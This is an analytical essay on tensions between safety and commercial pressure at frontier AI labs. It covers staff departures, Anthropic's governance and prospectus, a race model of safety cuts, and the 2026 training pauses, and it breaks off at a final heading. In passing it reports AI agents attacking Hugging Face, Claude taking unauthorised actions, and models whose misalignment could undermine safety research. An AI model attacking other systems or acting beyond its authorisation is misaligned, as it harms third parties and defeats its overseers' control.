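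Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products needed computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she also conceded that OpenAI probably needed a lot of money to build AGI. The lawyers were making the resource argument, that without products there would be no AGI to make safe. Campbell answered that building AGI without adequate safety measures did not fit the mission she had joined for.

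She said that the version of GPT-4 tested in India without the deployment safety board's approval did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. Although she was testifying on Musk's side, she agreed with OpenAI's lawyers that its approach to safety was probably better than that of xAI, which Musk founded.

### How many would have left anyway?

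People leave AI labs all the time, often for a rival that pays more. The best-known count of safety departures is Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's long-term safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 in roughly the first eight months of 2024. To know whether that is a lot, we need to compare it with an ordinary turnover rate.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that 67% of the people OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If OpenAI's staff left at a steady rate, about one in eight would leave within eight months. That would be about four people in a group of 30, whereas Kokotajlo's estimate implies that 14 left.

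His numbers are approximate, and he is a critic of the company. But even if he counted four people too many, the group lost more than twice as many as the ordinary rate would predict. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that size, though these people may have left for different reasons. A group that loses both its leaders and then its team would probably shrink quickly at any company, whatever it worked on.

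No comparable count exists for later years, and no lab publishes separate leaving rates for safety and product staff. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, compared with 22 at Anthropic. These ratios are even less useful than the earlier count because they don't show what share of staff left. A lab that loses 100 people and hires 570 has the same ratio as one of the same size that loses 300 and hires 1,710. Fast hiring also makes long-serving staff a smaller share of the workforce, even if few people leave. According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson wrote that three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, but that would be true at any company that had hired most of its staff since he joined.

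Product and business leaders have been leaving OpenAI too. Within about a month in the summer of 2026, it lost Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, Brad Lightcap, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. The heads of safety and ethics left in the same period. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes a source who saw the departures as an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders, and Simo had been on leave for her health. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, had left in June for the second time in two years (Fortune, 2026). The safety staff left while the company was replacing much of its senior management before selling shares to the public.

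A lab can also lose many people without any public dispute over safety. When staff left Thinking Machines, Murati's company, in early 2026, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with them told Fortune (2026) that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Fortune suggested that limited access to compute may also have mattered.

### The price of speaking, and the rewards

Much of a researcher's pay at an AI lab comes in shares. A company can discourage departing staff from criticising it by letting them keep shares they have already earned only if they sign a non-disparagement agreement. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) describes such terms in its summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. The company used these terms until May 2024, when they became public and it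 said it would release former employees from them.

A polite farewell from before that date is therefore weak evidence that the person had no complaints. Brundage's kind words about OpenAI count for more, because he wrote them five months after it. Even without a formal agreement, someone who still owns shares loses money if criticism lowers the value of those shares. In June 2024, insiders signed an open letter about their freedom to speak out. OpenAI responded in part by setting up an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

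Resigning publicly can also bring rewards. Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within days, and in November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. Nolan reported that Adler has co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Brundage left to start or join a nonprofit. Someone who sets up an organisation to check on AI labs benefits if the public thinks the labs need checking. None of this makes their warnings insincere, because people who believe AI is dangerous would want to do this kind of work.

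Some readers of Robinson's essay demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. The rule is sensible, but the answers would be hard to interpret, because wealth makes it easier both to criticise a former employer and to quit over a minor annoyance.

Coxon does fairly well on this test. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested (became his to keep). The company was about to sell shares to the public, so leaving then probably cost him a lot of money. He still had shares in OpenAI, which could gain from bad publicity for Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI as well.

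### People who agreed and stayed

Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow down automated AI development.

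Fear of AI doesn't by itself make people leave. Hubinger and Coxon seem to differ less about the danger than about whether a worried person does more good inside a lab. Resignations are therefore a poor measure of concern, because they leave out frightened people who think it is better to stay. Kokotajlo was less flattering about those who remain. He said that the majority view and staff's own incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company, so it is no surprise when a lab decides that humanity would benefit if it won the race.

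Several people who left still had good things to say about their old employers. Brundage wrote that for most people OpenAI was one of the most impactful places they could work, and that he was excited to see it "ramp up investment in safety culture and processes". Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working. According to Jarvis's summary, a former OpenAI engineer said that staff had good intentions and were trying to live up to an immense responsibility, but that the cost of chips shaped the company's priorities more than anything else. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he worried that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

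These accounts fit the resource view better, since well-meaning people under pressure could still do too little. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety staff leave because their colleagues don't care. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* that William Saunders left the Superalignment team because he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI". That comparison allows for a competent and well-meaning crew.

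### Many departures under one leader

Gizmodo lists five leaders of safety work who left OpenAI between May 2024 and July 2026: Leike, Brundage, Andrea Vallone, Achiam and Heidecke. They did different jobs and left at different times, so a quarrel between Altman and one difficult colleague can't account for all of them. But Altman was chief executive throughout. People would leave if he misled them, but also if he was honest and had too few chips to go round, or if he sincerely disagreed with them about which safety work mattered. Another departure would not show which of these explanations is right.

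Statements from the company's side add a little evidence. Altman said in a 2026 magazine profile that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of the traditional approach to AI safety, according to The Decoder. That difference in outlook would cause friction even if everyone trusted him. When Heidecke left, Mark Chen said that OpenAI was training models faster, that release cycles had become much shorter, and that coordinating safety was harder than ever. Chen had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and his account supports Robinson's complaint about time. It doesn't explain why Heidecke left, and as Gizmodo points out, nobody has produced direct evidence that he was pushed out to speed up launches.

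People who have worked at more than one lab are more useful evidence here, because their leader changed. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, moved to OpenAI in February 2026 to run its preparedness work, and Altman said the hire would let him "sleep better tonight". So at least one person who knew Anthropic from the inside was willing to do safety work under Altman. Coxon moved the other way, from Altman's company to Amodei's. If Altman's leadership were the whole problem, that move should have satisfied someone with Coxon's worries, but he left after four months.

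## Does the same conflict appear at labs with other leaders?

Anthropic is the best available test of whether the same conflict appears under different leaders. Its seven founders blamed OpenAI's leadership for much of what went wrong there, and they wrote the new company's rules themselves. If Altman and Brockman caused the conflict, Anthropic should have much less of it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI allow rougher comparisons because nobody designed them in response to OpenAI.

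### Who can overrule Amodei?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that this purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so legal form alone doesn't distinguish Anthropic from it.

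Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose some of the company's directors because it owns a single special share, which pays nothing. Its five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic announced that one of them is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

Anthropic's board has seven seats, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders elect three. The founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, so they control those shareholder-elected seats. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must approve the choice.

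If the trustees wanted the board to fire Amodei, they could supply three of the seven votes, and the fourth would have to come from a director the founders had accepted. The four OpenAI directors who fired Altman in 2023 needed no one else's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors if they disagree with them.

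In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and the choice of a central banker as a trustee fits that description.

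Outside investors would struggle to enforce the arrangement. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that they must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year to sue over the trust's terms. In a company worth about $1 trillion, that stake would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars.

Before he left OpenAI, Amodei reportedly demanded that its safety team have a veto over launches. At Anthropic, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. Sharma writes that the board and the trust must also approve if Anthropic's argument relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because a company can easily use its rivals' behavior as an excuse. But Sharma asks how Anthropic would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust,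 and the company hasn't yet had to demonstrate this.

Anthropic's founders therefore have more protection against a revolt than Altman had. They may reasonably believe that this makes the company safer, because they trust themselves more than they trusted him. Because of this protection, the absence of open conflict on Anthropic's board is poor evidence that everyone there agrees.

### What Anthropic tells investors

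About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it says some of its own staff share. Anthropic also warns that its models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect the problem.

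Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models. It adds that their abilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also tells investors that safety work may slow it down relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*).

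A company's lawyers list every danger they can think of in this part of a prospectus, because investors who were warned have a weaker case if they sue. So the statement that safety may reduce growth doesn't commit Anthropic to accepting less growth. Mowshowitz even thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. Still, its lawyers evidently considered the tradeoff real enough to warn shareholders about it.

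The same document describes a financial pressure that hardly existed when Amodei was arguing with Altman over a $1 billion investment. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. That is about eleven years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, though revenue had grown 45% in three months. Some contracts require minimum payments however little customers use, so Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips if it delayed a launch. Missing certain obligations could also trigger defaults on others.

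Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. If waiting that long would cause a financial crisis, the safety team's power to ask for a delay is of little use, even under a sympathetic chief executive.

### Tensions around the share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). At the ceremony in New York, Daniela Amodei emphasised the company's "safety-first" culture. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

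Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve that culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. Five unnamed people are a small sample, and those who have left may be more disappointed than those who stayed. But any company that grows this fast is likely to lose some of its early culture, and a sales manager hired by Anthropic in 2026 joined a large business rather than a small group of safety researchers.

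Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A lab with the most capable models can be the most dangerous even if it is more careful than its rivals, and Adler didn't mean that Anthropic's staff were the most careless. Anthropic replied that it wants to create a "race to the top", in which its commercial success pushes other companies to compete on safety.

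Amodei defended that strategy in October in a public exchange with the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The points Calvin raised included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the weakening of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei answered with decisions that he said had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the dispute with the Pentagon.

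The Pentagon dispute is the strongest example on Amodei's list because Anthropic lost a customer. Anthropic had refused to give the US military permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the models. Mowshowitz agrees that the items on the list were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

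Both lists can be accurate, since a lab can turn down some revenue for safety while speeding up everything else. The harder problem is Amodei's argument that the race to the top works much better when the company pursuing it is at the frontier. By that reasoning, almost any investment in a better model also helps safety, so it is hard to say what choosing products over safety would look like at Anthropic. A chief executive with no interest in safety could make the same argument.

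Investors have not yet punished Anthropic for caution. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that some investors might value the shares less because of its public benefit duty. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose when Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next model. One day's trading is weak evidence, because prices move for many reasons. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). That is about 2% of its workforce, but a much larger share of the people able to do such work.

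### Two labs, the same argument

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported rifts over whether to slow down at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, found much the same argument at the two companies. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

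Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. She didn't name the employees or say how many worked at each lab. They were predicting what executives would do, and described no case in which an executive had overruled a safety team to launch a model. Two dozen sources are good evidence of how much disagreement there is, but much weaker evidence of what the executives intend.

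OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It was responding to people who want labs to keep their best models for internal use only. Such a rule would end the conflict between product and safety for those models, but a lab could still use them to speed up its own research. Anthropic has a point, because unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

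Staff have more power in this argument than the Superalignment team had in 2024. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) attributes this to a shortage of elite researchers, some of whom have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At OpenAI, researchers criticised a political group that opposed strict AI regulation, and Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first to keep these researchers.

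A shortage of scientists can therefore help safety, because managers competing to employ them have to listen to them, at least while those scientists care about safety. OpenAI's spokesperson said that internal debate was good but that the company's policy positions were ultimately based on how fast the technology was advancing. But OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that it will tolerate only limited dissent.

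The main difference between the two labs is trust. Murati and Toner alleged that Altman misled his board about a safety review, and nobody in these accounts alleges the same of Amodei. The closest complaint came from Calvin, who objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' hacking was best understood as the result of a misconfigured test. Anthropic later backed away from that claim, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

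### Google DeepMind

After Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab, in 2014, the lab's founders spent years asking for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control a very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. Like Amodei at OpenAI a few months earlier, the founders had asked for authority and failed to get it.

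Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, stayed at his lab, unlike Amodei. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. He had lost the argument over independence but gained staff, computers and responsibility for Google's main models. Those gains probably help explain why DeepMind had no public split like OpenAI's, though Hassabis may also have got on better with his superiors.

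DeepMind doesn't have to sell anything to survive because Google profits from advertising, which ought to reduce the pressure on it. Yet Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the public could use the model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. Kokotajlo and Brundage had complained about limits on publishing at OpenAI, but such limits evidently don't depend on Altman.

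### Meta

The best-known fight at Meta was between research and products. Yann LeCun founded the company's research lab, FAIR, in 2013. In 2025, after a disappointing launch of Meta's Llama 4 models, Mark Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, to lead a new AI division. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team Wang had assembled to build its most advanced models. The next month, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company.

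LeCun had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so he disagreed with Meta about the science as well as the budget. He also dismisses fears that AI will take over. Meta favored work with a quicker return over long-term research, much as OpenAI did when it closed Superalignment, but hostility to safety can't explain Meta's choice. This is good evidence for the resource view, because long-term work seems vulnerable whatever its subject.

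Wang soon had a similar dispute, but this time he was defending research against products. In December 2025 The New York Times reported that two senior executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, wanted his team to use data from Facebook and Instagram to improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. His own arrival had weakened FAIR, so his defense of research suggests that a leader's position matters more in these disputes than who holds it.

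### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, now owns it. The lab began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. CNN reported that Musk had complained internally that Grok had too many restrictions, and that three members of xAI's already small safety team had left in the preceding weeks. We don't know whether they left over this. xAI first limited the image tool to paying customers. As regulators in several countries began to investigate, it stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

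A shortage of chips doesn't explain this well, as SpaceX has since reportedly agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, according to The State of AI. Musk regards many safeguards as censorship, so he would probably give them little weight however many chips he had. His lab also had less open conflict over safety than OpenAI, but a small team has little power to resist a dominant owner, and Campbell, who testified on Musk's side, thought OpenAI's approach was probably better.

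### What changes with the leader

The table sets one dispute at each lab beside OpenAI's board crisis.

| Lab | Who had the last word | Contested resource | Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The nonprofit board, on paper | Authority | Whether the directors could rely on Altman | Altman returned, and three of the four directors who fired him left the board |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The founders, with a trust that elects some directors | Time | How fast to build more capable models | A delay of at least six weeks in training the next one |
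| Google DeepMind, 2021 | Google | Authority | Legal independence from Google | Google refused |
| Meta, 2025 | Zuckerberg | Staff | Long-term research against quicker results | FAIR shrank and LeCun left |
| xAI, 2026 | Musk | Authority | Limits on the images Grok could make | New limits, under pressure from regulators |

All five labs face pressure in some form to keep up with rivals or please customers, though their leaders have little else in common. The question of who decides also comes up at all five. Whoever controlled the company usually won, and Musk conceded only when governments became involved. Safety was barely part of the argument at Meta, so it was not the losing side in every case.

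OpenAI is the only one of the five labs whose chief executive was accused of giving false accounts of safety reviews, and whose directors tried to fire him for it. This is the best evidence for the view that the conflict is personal. But in 2023 OpenAI was also the only one whose board had both the legal power and the votes to remove its leader. Hassabis answered to Google, Zuckerberg and Musk controlled their own companies, and Anthropic's founders have made themselves hard to remove. If one of these leaders had misled colleagues just as badly, those colleagues might have had no way to act on it, and outsiders might never have heard about it.

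### Are these separate tests?

We can't count the five labs as independent cases because staff move between them, as Coxon, Scandinaro and Anthropic's founders did. A complaint that appears at two labs may have started at one.

The labs also share owners and suppliers. The State of AI reports that Google holds about 14% of Anthropic, so Google profits when a competitor of its own lab does well. Anthropic reportedly rents chips from the company that owns xAI. All of the labs try to hire the same researchers, and most sell to the same customers. If one lab cuts its prices or launches early, it affects the others within weeks.

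The labs sometimes even change position at the same time. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on Saturday 12 September 2026. Their leaders were probably responding to the same run of security incidents, to similar worries among their staff, and to each other. New trust between them is a less likely explanation, because they had been feuding for years.

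## Can a lab afford to slow down for safety while rivals do not?

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and its technical lead to labs that keep going. If every lab fears this, all of them may take fewer precautions than any of their leaders want. This could happen even if executives are honest and safety budgets are generous.

### How a race cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

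Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5. A can keep at most 0.2 more safety than B and still win. If both start with a safety level of 0.9, A is ahead. B can take the lead by cutting its safety to just below 0.7, and A can regain it with a small cut of its own. The cuts can continue until B has no precautions left and A's safety is down to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

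A would have won even if both teams had kept complete safety, so the cuts only increased the danger. But A could not have kept complete safety and still won unless B did too.

B goes that far only if it thinks a win for A would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues use the term enmity, e, for how bad a team considers a rival's win, and measure it from 0 to 1. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, and 0 if there is a disaster.

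With an enmity of 0.5, B stops cutting safety sooner. If A keeps a safety level of 0.4, B can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting A win. To win the race, B would have to lower its own safety level to 0.2, which would also give it an expected value of 0.2, so it has no reason to try. The chance of disaster is then 60%. In general, A's safety level is its edge divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an edge of 0.2, A can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2 or less.

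Personal conflict can add to the pressure to race. An executive who thinks a rival is dishonest has more reason to fear that rival's success, so the quarrels that began at OpenAI could make several labs less careful. But a leader can have reason to race without disliking anyone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a lab leader who sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if his own lab builds the technology quickly, and 60% if someone else does. By that leader's estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

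### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also examined how much the teams' knowledge affects the chance of disaster. The table shows that chance, calculated with their formulas, for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
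| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

The teams are always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. According to the paper's abstract, danger also increases the more teams know, but the full results don't always fit that pattern. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know each other's capability as well as their own are safer than two that know only their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, whereas a team that knows everyone's takes risks when a rival is close behind.

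Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it rises to 80% if the teams know nothing about capabilities, and to 83% if each knows either its own or everyone's.

Frontier labs know a lot about each other because they publish test scores and can try each other's products. Their leads are also small, and the combination is dangerous in the race model.

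However, the percentages are not forecasts. The race in the model happens once and has one winner, while a real lab releases many AI systems and can recover from a late release. A real lab can also lose customers after an accident that does no other damage. The teams in the model agree on how dangerous each level of safety is, but the people who run AI labs do not.

### When safety helps a team win

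This model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Safety training that makes an AI more useful, as InstructGPT's did, doesn't fit that assumption. Suppose safety work also improves performance by b times the speed lost, so that a team's score is c − (1 − b)s. If b is 0.5, A's edge of 0.2 lets it keep 0.4 more safety than B, and the chance of disaster at the highest enmity falls from 80% to 60%. If b is greater than 1, more safety raises a team's score, and competition pushes both teams towards complete safety.

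Dario Amodei's "race to the top" amounts to a claim that b is larger than people think, partly because safety helps a lab hire. He writes that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that some candidates may name a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic. His larger objection is that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic gives other labs a reason to build superintelligence faster as well as to copy its precautions. He believes those precautions are inadequate, and if so, copying them does not make up for the added speed.

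Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says that the race to the top "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case for staying in front no matter what. An Anthropic comment from the autumn, "you can't do safety from second place", expressed the opposite view. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled it better.

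### Anthropic drops a promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to holding back a model it could not make safe, whatever its rivals did. In the race model, this is like fixing a safety level in advance. If a rival cuts its precautions far enough, the careful team loses, and its caution protects nobody because only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

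Goldman attributed the revision to competition. Amodei has defended it as necessary for flexibility, and he defended a second document, the "frontier compliance framework", on the same grounds. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had criticised the framework as weaker than the scaling policy and said it had no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

The flexibility could be useful, because a strict promise might force Anthropic to stop just as a less careful company was about to overtake it. But other labs could also tell from the old promise what Anthropic would do. Teams A and B could both have stayed safe if each had been able to rely on the other, and a rival can't rely much on a promise that a company withdraws when competition gets harder.

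### OpenAI stops some training

OpenAI faced the choice next. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company paused some work on its upcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "critical" as the threshold for models that could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm.

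Eleven days later, OpenAI explained itself in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited its own agents' attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the critical threshold. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on Astra for two weeks and put future training plans on hold while it improved its safety measures. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

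OpenAI's leaders had less choice about slowing down than leaders of a company with no warning signs. Their own framework called for slower development of a critical model, and their agents had just attacked another company. But the evidence was uncertain, and they chose to treat it cautiously. They were also rewriting the framework, so they could have changed the rule that supported the pause.

Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 1 September 2026). The company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules. When two rivals slow down at about the same time, neither loses much ground to the other, so similar accidents can make it easier for both labs to be cautious, even without an agreement.

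### Pachocki asks for limits on everyone

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a September essay that labs could not handle the danger individually. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the essay. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that "broader interventions are required". In Mowshowitz's summary, these include formal safety standards for labs and international coordination to enforce them.

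Pachocki expected progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. He thought nobody was prepared for the consequences. He also warned that reading a model's written reasoning, one of the main ways developers check what it is doing, was becoming less useful.

According to Mowshowitz, Pachocki thought the main remaining argument for making AI more capable was that people need powerful AI to defend computers against other powerful AI. This argument holds only if rivals keep building AI capable of more dangerous attacks, so a lab that accepts it has a reason to keep going until everyone stops.

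He also hoped that AI would take over much of the research on alignment. He wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but gave this a lower priority because automated alignment research was more urgent. Mowshowitz points out that a model able to do alignment research would closely resemble one able to improve itself. Such a model would improve both safety and performance, but it would also speed up the race, and the new safety methods might not arrive before the new dangers.

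### What Anthropic gave up in November

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. The company had decided it needed better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The security work is partly meant to stop anyone stealing the models' weights, the numbers they learn in training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

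Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei explaining that the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.

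A third measure deals with recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

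Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the training delay. Amodei expected this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers kept access to every existing model, including two that Anthropic had released on 9 November.

| Measure | What the lab gave up | What it kept |
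|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on Astra, and its schedule for later training | The power to decide when to resume |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks before pretraining its next model | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic's release pause | Sales of new frontier models | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks of a new model's help with capabilities research | The option to end the experiment |

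### Six weeks, or three days?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, modeled the training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The group wants AI research to stop as soon as possible, so it would probably have called almost any voluntary delay too short. It did praise other parts of Amodei's plan.

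Amodei's six weeks and Lifland's three days measure different things. A company can start training a model six weeks late without delaying most of the discoveries that lead to dangerous AI, because its researchers keep running experiments. The delay could therefore hurt Anthropic's business badly while giving the world very little extra time to prepare.

Anthropic didn't delay mainly to give the world more time, though. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside the company can yet judge how much its security has improved.

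Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have more effect than the training delay, even though it sounds shorter. This is probably because the wait applies to each new model, whereas the training delay happens once. He estimates that if Anthropic kept using the wait as AI sped up its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the longer ones generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

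### Was it a real sacrifice?

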